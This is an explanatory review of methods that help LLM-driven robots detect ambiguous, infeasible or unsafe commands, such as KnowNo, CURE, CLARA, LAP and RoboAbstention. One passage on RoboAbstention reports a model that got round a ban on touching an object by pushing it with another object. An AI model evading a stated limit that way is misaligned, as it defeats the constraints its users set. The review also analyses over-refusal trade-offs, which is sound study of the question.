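| Total entropy of the answers | 54.9% | 66.0% |
| The model's stated confidence that the input is ambiguous | 55.0% | 57.9% |
| Ensemble that varies the worked examples in the prompt | 53.6% | – |
| Ambiguity term, with clarifications from a language model | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Ambiguity term, with the dataset's own clarifications | 89.8% | 96.7% |

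Total entropy was barely better than guessing on AmbigQA, which supports splitting it into ambiguity and ignorance. The ensemble also failed, giving ambiguous and unambiguous questions the same average ambiguity estimate of 0.13. The new method, at 71.7%, still puts more than one pair in four in the wrong order. AmbigInst is easier because its ambiguities are explicit by design. A model from the same family also wrote both the instructions and their clarifications.

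Hou and colleagues also ran the clarified questions through the procedure again, and the ambiguity estimates fell sharply. This check is sensible, but it does little to detect ambiguities that the clarification prompt consistently misses, because both rounds used the same prompt.

They caution that the remainder estimates the model's ignorance only if ambiguous input is the only source of randomness in the answer, and they acknowledge that calling it "epistemic" departs from the traditional definition. Their experiments mainly test the ambiguity term.

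### When an ignorant planner writes the interpretations

Replacing the model's clarifications with the dataset's own raised the AUROC by 18 points on AmbigQA and 15 on AmbigInst, so the result depends heavily on the source of the clarifications. In a robot, the language model that chooses the actions will often generate the clarifications too, and its lack of knowledge can then distort the estimates of both ambiguity and ignorance.

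If the planner never generates the rice as an option, all its interpretations lead to the soup. The ambiguity estimate is therefore zero, so the robot heats the soup without asking.

A planner that lacks knowledge may also add a reading that an informed planner would reject. With a plastic and a metal bowl on the counter, a planner that knows nothing about metal in microwaves may list both "the plastic bowl" and "the metal bowl" as possible meanings. The planner is certain what to do under each reading, so the method reports 1 bit of ambiguity and no ignorance, even though the uncertainty comes from the planner's ignorance and not from the command.

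Sampling adds a smaller error. Suppose a planner chooses between the plastic and the metal bowl at random, and two clarifications differ only in wording. By chance, seven of ten answers might be the plastic bowl after one clarification and three of ten after the other. The formula then gives 0.12 bits of ambiguity where there is none. More samples shrink this error but slow the robot down, since five interpretations with ten answers each already take 50 answers per decision.

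Nahum and colleagues conclude that answers can be redundant or even misleading as a signal of ambiguity. Their method estimates ambiguity from the interpretations alone, and they report that it detects ambiguity better, with much less computation and less "epistemic leakage". Skipping the answers removes the sampling error, but the metal bowl would still appear among the interpretations. A robot would also count readings that lead to the same action as separate, unless it merged them afterwards.

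Explicitly generating interpretations still has an advantage over monitoring the planner's confidence. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that language models can pick an arbitrary reading of an ambiguous input and answer with apparent confidence. With Gemma 3 12B, uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous inputs than for questions the model answered incorrectly.

An engineer can also have another model write the interpretations. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model for this in under ten minutes on four GPUs, and it reached 67.1% on AmbigQA. In robotics, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* uses hypothesised intents to help choose between a robot's candidate actions.

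### CURE's three scores

In *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025) train small networks to judge a plan after the planner has made it. Their method, CURE, feeds the command, the scene and the plan into a Llama model. It uses the resulting internal activations as a numerical description of the task and computes three scores from them.

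The *clarity score* $A_{\text{amb}}$ is meant to be 1 for an ambiguous command and 0 for a clear one. A small network trained on labelled tasks estimates it. A slower alternative is to prompt a language model to list every object and destination that fits the command, and count the command as ambiguous if more than one fits.

The *familiarity score* $A_{\text{sim}}$ comes from random network distillation, a technique from reinforcement learning. It trains one network to copy the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on known tasks. The copy is accurate on tasks like those in training and poor on others, so the distance between the two outputs shows how unfamiliar a new task is. Despite its name, the score is high for unfamiliar tasks.

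The third score, $p$, is the plan's expected success rate. The network that estimates clarity also estimates $p$, but it learns to predict success only from clear tasks. For an ambiguous command, $p$ is therefore an extrapolation. It can be read as the chance that the plan would work if the robot had understood the user correctly.

Familiarity is an indirect measure of ignorance. A language model may know a lot about a task absent from CURE's training, and it may fail at a familiar one. If the training tasks include many metal bowls and the planner gets them all wrong, the problem can show up only in the success estimate, not in the familiarity score.

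Yin and colleagues combine the scores into a single uncertainty $U$:

$$U = 1 - \alpha_1\,(1-\alpha_2 A_{\text{amb}})\,p + \alpha_3 A_{\text{sim}}, \qquad \alpha_1 = 1,\ \alpha_2 = 0.6,\ \alpha_3 = 30$$

They tested it on KnowNo's kitchen and simulated tabletop tasks. The rank correlation in the table measures how well a method's confidence follows actual success. The other column measures how much the robot gains by handing its most uncertain tasks to a person first, on a scale where 0 is the same as choosing tasks at random and 1 is perfect.

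| Test | Method | Rank correlation | Gain from choosing when to get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Introspective planning | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 0.336 | 0.395 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo with the ambiguity prompt | 0.426 | 0.501 |
| Kitchen | CURE without familiarity | 0.417 | 0.483 |
| Kitchen | CURE | 0.454 | 0.534 |
| Kitchen | CURE with the ambiguity prompt | 0.466 | 0.547 |
| Tabletop | KnowNo | 0.302 | 0.351 |
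| Tabletop | CURE without familiarity | 0.610 | 0.703 |
| Tabletop | CURE | 0.635 | 0.732 |

CURE beat KnowNo clearly in the tabletop setting and by a smaller margin in the kitchen setting. The published p-values are consistent with about 300 kitchen tasks. With that many tasks, each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way, so the ranking of the closest variants is unreliable. Yin and colleagues also chose the weights in the kitchen setting, which may make the kitchen results look better than they would otherwise.

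Much of the gain in the kitchen seems to come from recognising ambiguity. Adding the ambiguity prompt to KnowNo raised its correlation from 0.336 to 0.426, while familiarity added only 0.037 to CURE. The text says the improved KnowNo combines the prompt with KnowNo's confidence, but the appendix formula also includes a success estimate, which may account for part of the gain. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that an ambiguity signal also improved error prediction across all the language models, datasets and uncertainty measures it tested.

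KnowNo returns a set instead of a number, so Yin and colleagues used the probability of its best option as its confidence, which means the comparison does not test KnowNo's whole procedure. Introspective planning's score near zero is also hard to interpret. Yin and colleagues suggest that its high initial success rate may be the reason. A correlation does become unreliable when there are few failures to rank, but they do not test this explanation. Introspective planning also scored close to zero on the measure of gain, which corrects for the initial success rate. A method can reduce needless questions and still rank its remaining failures badly, so this result doesn't contradict the fall in over-asking that Liang and colleagues found.

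CURE's scores are also uncalibrated, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. A value of $U = 0.3$ does not mean a 30% chance of failure, and $U$ can even exceed 1 because the familiarity term has no upper limit. An engineer would have to use labelled cases to set a threshold, and retrain the networks for a new set of tasks.

### How the formula mixes the causes again

CURE estimates three things and then adds them into one number. Very different situations can therefore have the same uncertainty:

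| Situation | $A_{\text{amb}}$ | $p$ | $A_{\text{sim}}$ | $U$ | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous command, familiar task | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.64 | Ask what the user means |
| Clear command, plan likely to fail | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 | Find a better plan or call for help |
| Clear command, unfamiliar task | 0 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.64 | Check the plan before acting |

The ambiguous command gives $U = 1 - (1-0.6)\times 0.9 = 0.64$. A clear command with a success estimate of 0.36 gives the same value, $U = 1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. A robot that uses only $U$ therefore can't tell the two cases apart, and the same problem arises if it uses only the size of a prediction set.

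The obvious remedy is to give each of the three scores its own threshold, but the accuracy of a robot built this way is unknown. Yin and colleagues measure how well the combined score predicts success. They do not report how often the clarity score flags ambiguous commands or wrongly flags clear ones.

The labels can also be misleading. Yin and colleagues count clarity as part of epistemic uncertainty, while Hou and colleagues treat ambiguity as aleatoric. CURE's "intrinsic" uncertainty is the expected failure rate, which is supposed to reflect factors in the environment. But a planner that picks the metal bowl because it lacks a fact would also raise the failure rate, so the measure includes some of the planner's ignorance.

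### Five evaluators for surgical commands

In *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025) apply conformal prediction to the ambiguity of the command itself. A surgeon who tells a robot assistant to "adjust the position slightly and proceed" has not specified what to move or how far. Before the robot acts, a language model rates the command from 0 (clear) to 10 (very ambiguous) five times, each time with a different prompt. With one prompt, the model goes through the instruction step by step. With the others, it looks for unclear wording, missing context, incomplete procedures and misunderstandings that could cause harm.

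The method takes the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the five ratings. It then measures how unusual the command would be among past commands with each label:

$$\text{NC}_{\text{label}} = |\mu - \mu_{\text{label}}| + 0.5\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\mu_{\text{label}}$ is the average rating of the calibration commands with that label. Suppose it is 7 for ambiguous commands and 2 for clear ones, and a new command gets ratings of 8, 7, 6, 6 and 3. The mean is 6 and the variance is 3.5, so the command scores 2.75 as an ambiguous command and 5.75 as a clear one. The method converts both scores into conformal p-values and keeps each label whose p-value is above 0.1. It returns the label if it keeps exactly one, and "uncertain" if it keeps both or neither.

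Because the variance counts against both labels, strong disagreement between the evaluators tends to produce the result "uncertain". The robot thus gets a separate signal when the detector is unsure, which a single ambiguity score would not provide. Either result, "ambiguous" or "uncertain", can trigger a request for clarification, and another prompt turns the ratings into advice such as "Specify the location of the tissue to be cut".

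Davila and colleagues calibrated the method on 40 commands and tested it on 20 ambiguous and 20 clear ones. They don't state whether the calibration and test sets overlap. With Llama 3.2 11B, the method recognised 16 of the ambiguous commands and 12 of the clear ones, an accuracy of 70%. With Gemma 3 12B, it recognised 17 of the ambiguous commands and 16 of the clear ones, an accuracy of 82.5%. Because the test used only 40 commands, the true accuracy with Gemma could plausibly be between 68% and 91%.

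The results for each type of ambiguity come from five commands and do not add up to the totals. Llama's sum to 12 ambiguous commands recognised instead of 16, and Gemma's to 16 instead of 17. Gemma found only three of the five ambiguities that could cause harm, which is worrying for surgery even in such a small sample.

Five prompts are also less independent than five experts. Lin and colleagues warn that agreement between agents with a shared training history may reflect shared errors. If the model misses one of a surgical term's two meanings, all five evaluators may rate the command as clear. The method also estimates only ambiguity, not whether the planner has the knowledge to carry out a clear command.

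### Two numbers from one prompt

Matsnev's *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* uses a single prompt to estimate both ambiguity and ignorance. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning and a *request uncertainty* between 0 and 1, then an action and its *action confidence*. It also gives a short explanation for each number. A request uncertainty of 0 means the goal has one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification.

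The prompt needs neither the model's probabilities nor repeated sampling, so it also works with commercial models that return only text. Matsnev tested it with five models, using 100 of the half-underspecified household tasks and 100 similar tasks in a simulated online shop. If the agent asked about an underspecified task, it received the full instruction.

The table shows the household results. Precision is the share of underspecified tasks, meaning those with a missing detail, among the tasks in which the agent asked a question. Recall is the share of all underspecified tasks in which the agent asked a question. F1 combines the two. The comparison method elicits a single confidence score at each step.

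| Model | F1, single score | F1, two scores | Precision, two scores | Recall, two scores | Task success, single to two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 36% to 46% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 54% to 23% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 65% to 69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 24% to 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 27% to 28% |

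The average F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.68, but an agent that asked about every task would score 0.67, because half its questions would be needed and it would miss no task that needed one. The accuracy of 68% is more informative, since always asking would give about 50%. In the shop, using two scores again worked better than using one, but the average F1 was only 0.46 and the decision to ask was right just 49% of the time.

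The threshold also has to suit the model, since the same stated number evidently means different things from different models. When Matsnev raised the threshold to 0.75, DeepSeek's F1 in the household rose to 0.88, while GPT-5.1 asked about only 4% of the underspecified tasks.

Extra instructions may also distract the agent from the task. Across all the tests, average success fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with two scores. When only the agent with two scores failed, Matsnev found that it often spent much of its reasoning on whether the goal was complete and little on the action.

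The action confidence is the weaker of the two estimates. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in every test. On the standard household tasks, its combined confidence over all steps predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.90, but one divided by the number of steps reached 0.99. Failed attempts take more steps, so a high AUROC doesn't necessarily show that the agent can detect gaps in its knowledge. Matsnev expects that training models to separate the two kinds of uncertainty will help more than better prompts.

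### Whether the division holds for agents that can ask

Hou and colleagues call ambiguity irreducible but advise users to reword an ambiguous question, which is consistent only if "irreducible" means that training cannot reduce it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) favours a wider use of "epistemic", as its title indicates. If the term covers anything the robot could still find out, it includes the user's wishes, and CURE's classification makes sense.

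Kirchhof and colleagues show that the definitions conflict even without a conversation. If only two planners are still plausible, and one assigns all its probability to the plastic bowl and the other to the metal bowl, ignorance is at its maximum when defined as disagreement between plausible models but close to its minimum when defined as the number of models that remain plausible. Under a third definition, distance from the training data, ignorance could be high or low, depending on how many similar scenes the training data contained. CURE's familiarity score uses this third definition, so it could differ from an ensemble's estimate even if both were perfectly accurate.

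*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the division with a proof. The proof uses a case where a hidden fact fully determines the answer, so the uncertainty isn't random. More data of the usual kind never reveals this fact, but a single observation of another kind does. Similarly, no number of photographs taken from above would show a mark on the underside of a bowl. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on how the robot can gather information, so an engineer has to specify whether it can ask, look again or consult a manual.

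*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the two categories with measures based on a particular decision and the harm from getting it wrong. This suits a robot well because two choices may both have an entropy of 1 bit even when one mistake is much worse than the other. Confusing two identical mugs does no harm, but confusing plastic with metal can start a fire.

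Despite these objections, Kirchhof and colleagues grant that the old terms remain useful during training, for example when choosing which data to collect. They also prefer numbers to written explanations when another program must act on the result, as in a robot's decision rule. Lin and colleagues keep the distinction because the two causes call for different actions. They treat the claim that even two numbers may not suffice for agents as a position, not an established result, because none of the agent systems they reviewed implements the proposed design.

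Much of the criticism doesn't apply to the split by interpretation, because the split doesn't depend on which uncertainty is reducible in general. It measures how much the robot's choice of action depends on what the user meant. Kirchhof and colleagues start similarly, by writing a model's prediction as an average over the tasks the user may have in mind. They call the resulting uncertainty *underspecification* and classify it as neither aleatoric nor epistemic.

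Their evidence that estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty rise and fall together points to a more practical problem, because a good definition doesn't guarantee a good estimate. An engineer can test for this by giving the robot the same command in two scenes, one with soup and rice and one with a plastic bowl and a metal bowl. The ambiguity score should be high only in the soup and rice scene. Adding the fact about metal to the prompt should then lower the ignorance score in the bowl scene without changing the ambiguity score in the soup and rice scene. Hou, Yin, Matsnev and their colleagues don't report such a test.

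## Recognising impossible and unsafe requests

A robot can estimate ambiguity and its own ignorance perfectly and still have no right action to take. The command "Put the metal bowl in the microwave" is unambiguous, and the planner may know exactly how to carry it out. If the robot asks "Do you mean the metal bowl?", an honest user says yes, and the action is still dangerous. Asking also fails when a user requests a rubber duck in a kitchen that has none. If the robot asks "The sponge or the apple?", it offers two things the user did not want, and no answer would make the request possible.

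### A correct set can contain a harmful action

In KnowNo, the correct option is the one the user wants. If a user wants the metal bowl heated and the calibration label records this, a prediction set containing that action counts as correct.

Safe Mobile Manipulation labels impossible and unsafe requests "an option not listed here", which leaves it unclear whether the planner should write more options or the robot should stop. Separate answer letters for "this cannot be done" and "this should not be done" would show the difference.

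The robot may not use the extra letters when it should, because coverage is only guaranteed on average. In *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026), 13 of 258 instructions are infeasible, or about 5%. If the robot is allowed to be wrong on 15% of instructions, it could miss all 13 and still reach its target. One instruction in the dataset is both ambiguous and infeasible. A kitchen example would be "put the bowl in the oven" when there are two bowls and no oven. Asking which bowl would waste the user's time.

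### How CLARA sorts commands

CLARA, a method by Park and colleagues, labels each command as clear, ambiguous or infeasible. It uses only the text a language model returns, so it also works with models whose probabilities are not available.

CLARA first prompts the model for the next action 15 times. Each time it draws different worked examples at random, shuffles the list of objects and tells the model to consider the ambiguity of the goal. The answers to a clear command should stay the same, while the answers to an unclear one should change with the examples. CLARA turns the words that vary, such as the object to pick up, into word embeddings and averages the distances between all pairs of answers:

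$$\sigma = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big\lVert g(y_i^k)-g(y_j^k)\big\rVert$$

Here $H$ is the number of answers (15), $K$ the number of words that can vary in each answer, $y_i^k$ the $k$-th such word in answer $i$, and $g$ the embedding. In a worked example from Park and colleagues, the command is "pick a block" and three answers name the yellow, red and blue blocks. The distances are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, so the uncertainty $\sigma$ is about 2.2.

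The threshold is the 80th percentile of $\sigma$ among commands known to be clear. CLARA treats commands below it as clear, and the robot acts on them. Commands above it go to a second prompt, which describes the robot and its possible actions and asks whether the robot can do the task, yes or no. A simple program searches the reply for "yes", and CLARA labels the command ambiguous if the reply contains it and infeasible if not.

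For an ambiguous command, the model then completes the sentence "this code is uncertain because" and writes a question for the user. In the blocks example, the reason is that the task gives no criteria for choosing a block, and the question is about those criteria. CLARA adds the user's answer to the prompt and estimates the uncertainty again. The robot acts if the new value is below the threshold and can ask again if it isn't.

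This order leaves a serious gap when the planner is confident. If all 15 answers to "put the metal bowl in the microwave" are the same, the uncertainty is zero and the robot acts without a feasibility check. Even if the command reached the check, its prompt covers whether the robot *can* do the task, not whether it should.

The percentile causes a smaller problem, because about one in five clear commands will exceed the threshold. A correct "yes" then gets them labelled ambiguous, since CLARA can't change them back to "clear". When Park and colleagues tested it on simulated block-moving tasks with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the robot asked for clarification on 72% of the ambiguous commands and 27% of the clear ones.

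CLARA also has no label for a planner's lack of knowledge. In a simulated household, a user told the robot to put "something" in a drawer and, when asked, specified the saltshaker. The robot searched two countertops, then asked where the saltshaker was. In another run, it found the saltshaker by opening a cabinet. Park and colleagues acknowledge that CLARA misclassifies this kind of planning uncertainty as an ambiguous command.

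The keyword rule can let an infeasible request through. In one trial, a user wanted coffee "with a sleeve" for a person in a blue shirt, but there was no such coffee. The model replied "Yes, if given more information", adding that it could then determine whether the scene contained the object. Because the reply contained "yes", the program treated the request as feasible, and the robot asked which person in a blue shirt the user meant. The user pointed out that there was only one. The uncertainty fell to zero in the second estimate, but this showed only that the model's answers had become consistent. The robot then picked an ordinary can of Starbucks coffee.

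### What the SaGC dataset and the robot trials show

To test CLARA, Park and colleagues built a dataset called SaGC, with about 5,200 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots in 15 scenes. They wrote 105 goals by hand and had GPT-3.5 write the rest to fit requested labels. Four people then checked the results and changed about 10% of the labels. The dataset contains 1,749 certain, 1,560 ambiguous and 1,917 infeasible commands.

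CLARA with InstructGPT labelled 71.0% of the commands correctly, compared with 53.2% for a prompt that asks directly for one of the three labels. Always answering "infeasible" would score about 37%. CLARA's accuracy was 55.6% with GPT-3.5 and 44.7% with a small LLaMA model. Park and colleagues don't break these figures down by class, so the robot might attempt many of the infeasible commands. The closest substitute for that breakdown is a test on 216 commands that mix a feasible task with an infeasible one, such as "bake buns and repair the desk" for a cooking robot. CLARA labelled 87% of them correctly.

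A trained classifier can do better, but only for the types of robot it was trained on. BERT, an older language model, reached 92.6% accuracy after training on 1,000 labelled commands. When Park and colleagues trained it on two types of robot and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to 33.3%, no better than guessing among three labels. BERT had evidently learned which words go with which label, and those links differ between robots. CLARA makes related mistakes. It classified a command to clean the kitchen "after cooking a meal" as feasible for a cooking robot, apparently because of the word "cooking". It also generated an "organize" action for a robot that can only clean and wipe.

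Ivanova and colleagues object that the commands SaGC labels ambiguous are only underspecified. "Cook something delicious" has many good outcomes, and a robot can choose one without asking. The labelling rules support this objection. Under the instructions to SaGC's checkers, a command is ambiguous if several answers could apply or if it contains a word like "any", but a user who wants "any drink" has said that the choice doesn't matter. CLARA classed "Cook something delicious for me" as clear and planned to serve bacon and bread. Under SaGC's labels, that is an error, although many users would be content with the meal. The objection doesn't apply to the infeasible labels, so SaGC is more useful for testing whether a robot refuses when it should than whether it asks when it should.

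In the trials on real hardware, a robot arm that could only hand objects to people received six commands of each type. The infeasible ones included wiping the desk and smashing an object. The table shows how many commands led to a question.

| Command type | Right response | Questions with GPT-3.5 | Questions with InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Act | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Ambiguous | Ask | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
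| Infeasible | Decline | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Overall accuracy was 67% with GPT-3.5 and 89% (16 of 18) with InstructGPT. The table accounts for both of InstructGPT's errors, one needless question and one missing question, so it must have recognised all six infeasible commands. Six is a very small sample, though, and the robot declined to smash things only because it had no action for smashing. If an engineer added one, that reason for refusing would no longer apply.

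### LAP: checking each option

Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, check the options instead of the command. Their method starts from KnowNo's lettered options and multiplies each option's probability by a feasibility score:

$$p(y) = p^*(y)\cdot a(y)$$

The planner's own probability is $p^*(y)$, and $a(y)$ can come from three scores. The *context* score is 1 if every object named in the option is on the robot's list of objects in the scene, and 0 otherwise. The *perception* score is the average probability that an image model gives those objects. The *prompt* score is the probability that a language model answers "True" when asked whether the action is possible and safe in the scene. In the kitchen, multiplying the context and prompt scores gave the best results.

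Suppose the command is "heat the bowl in the microwave", with a plastic bowl on the left and a metal one on the right. The planner's output also includes a ceramic bowl that does not exist. The numbers are illustrative, and the cut-off is 0.21 as in the earlier examples.

| Option | Planner's probability | Objects present | Possible and safe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the left bowl (plastic) | 0.48 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.456 |
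| Heat the right bowl (metal) | 0.43 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.017 |
| Heat the ceramic bowl | 0.09 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

LAP's feasibility scores reflect a fact that the planner's own scores did not, so only the plastic bowl passes and the robot heats it. Without the feasibility scores, both real bowls would pass and the robot would ask for help.

Mullen and Manocha tested LAP on KnowNo's tasks with GPT-4. In the kitchen, at a 70% success rate, the help rate fell from 63% with KnowNo to 42% with LAP. In the block-moving simulation, at a 60% success rate, it fell from 30.1% to 8.9%. They compared the methods across a range of thresholds rather than calibrating to a target, so these results have no coverage guarantee.

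The prompt may partly explain the kitchen result. One of its worked examples has a metal bowl, a plastic bowl and a microwave on the counter and marks heating the metal bowl as "False". KnowNo's kitchen tasks contain almost the same case, so LAP's success there doesn't show that the model would recognise a new hazard. The tests also gave the robot a correct list of objects. A vision model wrote the list in 20 further scenarios and invented objects in four of them. The context score would not have filtered out those objects, but the perception score helped to do so.

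Now suppose both bowls are metal and the left one gets a safety score of 0.05. The three products are 0.024, 0.017 and 0, all below the cut-off of 0.21, so the set is empty. LAP's robot asks for help whenever the set does not hold exactly one option, so it asks the user for help when it should refuse. Mullen and Manocha's help rate leaves out this request because it counts only sets with more than one option. Part of the reported drop may come from leaving out such requests.

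The cut-off determines whether the result is unhelpful or dangerous. At 0.02, only the left bowl would pass, and the robot would put it in the microwave without asking. That cut-off is within the tested range of 0.0000001 to 0.7. Rescaling the products to add up to 1 would also be a mistake, because the two metal bowls would then score 0.58 and 0.42, and the robot would ask "left or right?" again.

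Multiplying scores can lower a dangerous option's combined score, but it rules the option out only if one of the scores is exactly zero. A single score for "possible and safe" also doesn't show why an option was rejected. A user could move a bowl closer if it was rejected for being out of reach, but that would be bad advice if it was rejected for being metal.

### Robots that learn to reject commands

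CLARA and LAP work with planners that write actions in words. A *vision-language-action model* instead turns camera images and a command directly into movements, and it usually has no way to decline. *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) presents Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), a method for training such a model to reject *false-premise* commands, which mention objects or conditions absent from the scene.

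The training data mix correct commands with two kinds of false commands. Some name a plausible object that is missing, such as a safe when only a jar is present. The model learns to reply that it sees no safe and to ask whether the user means the jar. Other false commands are absurd, such as "open the top elephant", and the model learns to reply that it can't find an elephant and to stop.

Hsieh and colleagues tested IVA on nine simulated tasks with 25 episodes each. It detected every plausible false premise and, averaged over the tasks, about 96% of the absurd ones. The original model detected none because it had not been trained to reject requests. The abstract printed in *Do What?* gives the gain in detection as 97.56%, while the online abstract gives 58.89%. The per-task results support the higher figure.

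IVA succeeded on 42.7% of correct commands and the original model on 38.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Wrong refusals therefore can't have lowered the overall success rate much, but their exact rate is unknown, because a failed episode may be due to a wrong refusal or a clumsy movement. IVA did worse than the original model at opening a drawer, putting money in a safe and turning a tap. The test commands were short and followed the same patterns as the training data, which probably made the false ones easy to spot.

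*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of bad commands, including unsafe ones. Its benchmark, RAMA, has about 14,400 defective instructions. About a third replace one detail of a correct command, such as changing "push the blue block" to "push the orange block" when there is no orange block, and about half replace several details at once. GPT-4o wrote the unsafe and nonsensical instructions. In the RationalVLA model, a vision-language model outputs either a signal for a separate movement policy to act or a signal to reject the command.

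Song and colleagues compare this design with a separate vision-language model that screens commands and passes the good ones to the movement policy. They accept that a strong screening model can filter out bad commands effectively, but object that the movement policy then receives only the original words and often misunderstands a complex command.

RationalVLA's success rate on the last task in a sequence was 14.5% higher than that of the other methods. But this mostly measures how well the robot carries out good commands, because the defective instruction at the start of each sequence doesn't count towards the success rate, and Song and colleagues designed it not to disturb the tasks that follow. The test set also has only 25 unsafe instructions, so even a robot that rejected all of them could plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 11%. And because RationalVLA has one reject signal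 for all defects, the user can't tell from the signal alone whether the block is missing or the action is dangerous.

### How often current planners decline

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether general vision-language models abstain when they should, either by asking for clarification or by declining. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, pairs 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. It covers missing objects, ambiguous objects, underspecified goals, personal preferences, physical impossibilities, missing abilities, contradictions and false premises, but leaves out harmful instructions. Asking and declining both count as abstaining, so the score doesn't show whether a model chose the right one.

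Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest abstention rate, at 39.0%. The rate was 16.5% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model made for planning robot actions, and 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B. Across the six main models, the average rate was 41.3% when the object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. In those ambiguous cases, the models usually picked one of the objects.

Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family did no better than smaller ones, and more reasoning made them abstain less. Yeke and colleagues suggest the extra reasoning helps a model find a workaround. GPT-5.4 sometimes planned to squeeze or lift an object to learn a property it had no sensor for, and sometimes got round a ban on touching an object by pushing it with another object.

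Telling the models that they may abstain had a much larger effect. On 1,000 of the instructions, the robotics model's rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8%, and to 93.6% when the prompt also contained examples. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate rose from 15.4% to 88.6% with both the permission and the examples. So the low initial rates reflect the prompt as much as the models' abilities.

An engineer should not copy such a prompt without testing it on commands the robot should carry out. Every instruction in RoboAbstention calls for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. Even a small rate of wrong refusals matters because most commands are feasible. Suppose 50 of 1,000 commands are impossible, and a check catches 90% of them but also rejects 5% of the others. The robot refuses 45 commands correctly and about 48 wrongly, so more than half of its refusals are mistakes.

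The labels can also encourage robots to refuse too early. RoboAbstention penalises a model for planning to search for an object that isn't in the photograph, but a household robot asked for a mug should probably open the cupboard. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests robots that have to explore before concluding that an object is absent. A language model replaces the target in a navigation instruction with a plausible object, and a vision-language model confirms that the object isn't there. When a navigation system was just given an extra "not found" action, it could give up too soon. A robot therefore needs a rule for how far to search. Its object detector also needs testing. In one of CLARA's trials, the camera software missed a can of Red Bull, and the robot declared a feasible request infeasible.

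If the user says "turn off the monitor" and it is already off, for example, the robot only has to say so. It doesn't need to ask a question or refuse the request.

### Where to put the checks

An engineer can check a command before the planner scores any options, build the check into the calibrated scores, or filter the finished prediction set. A fourth approach, used by CLARA, is to check only uncertain commands. The choice determines what happens when the check is wrong.

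| Place of the check | It rejects a good request or option | It accepts a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Before scoring, on the command | The robot refuses, and calibration cannot correct it | The planner chooses among bad options |
| Within calibration, in the scores | The cut-off can fall for every command, which adds needless questions | A harmful option keeps a high score |
| After calibration, on the set | Coverage falls, and a needed question can disappear | The robot offers or carries out a harmful action |
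| Only when uncertainty is high | The robot wrongly refuses an uncertain command | The robot acts or asks, and confident bad plans are never checked |

A check on the command alone saves time when the requested object is absent or there is no oven. But coverage then applies only to commands that pass the check, and the engineer should calibrate on cases that have passed it too. If the check wrongly rejects 4% of good commands and the prediction sets cover 85% of the rest, the robot finds the right option for only about 82% of all good commands. A command-level check also has trouble with "place the bowl in the microwave" when one bowl is metal, because the command's safety depends on which bowl the user means.

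Scores like LAP's can separate those readings, and calibrating on the multiplied scores keeps the coverage guarantee. However, mistakes in the check also affect other commands. In the earlier calibration with 19 cases, the 17th smallest score sets the threshold. If the check wrongly gives the right option a score of zero in two cases, the error budget covers both. A third such mistake lowers the cut-off to zero, so every option passes, including the metal bowl.

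Filtering the finished set avoids this because a rejected option stays out regardless of the cut-off. It also helps explain why a set is empty. If the calibrated set held two bowls and the filter removed both as unsafe, the robot can refuse on safety grounds. If the set was already empty before filtering, the planner gave every option a low score. The filter reduces coverage by at most the share of cases in which it removes the right option. If it did so in 4% of cases, a guarantee of 85% would fall to 81%.

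A filter can also cause the robot to take a wrong action when it should have asked a question. Suppose the set contains the soup and the rice, and the filter mistakenly removes the rice as out of reach. One option remains, so the robot heats the soup without asking. An engineer can prevent this by letting the robot act without asking only if the set had one option before the filter, or if the removed options were unsafe. If an option was removed only as out of reach, the robot should tell the user before it chooses the other.

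Filtering after calibration is the best basis for a kitchen robot, with a quick check before the filter for commands that name absent objects. The safety check should run on every action, even when it is the only option in a set, and should be able to block it. The system should report feasibility separately, and that result can also cover cases where the movement policy lacks the skill for a reasonable request. The engineer can run the calibration cases through the whole system and count a miss each time the filter removes a correct option. If those misses exceed the error budget, no cut-off can reach the target, and the filter needs repair.

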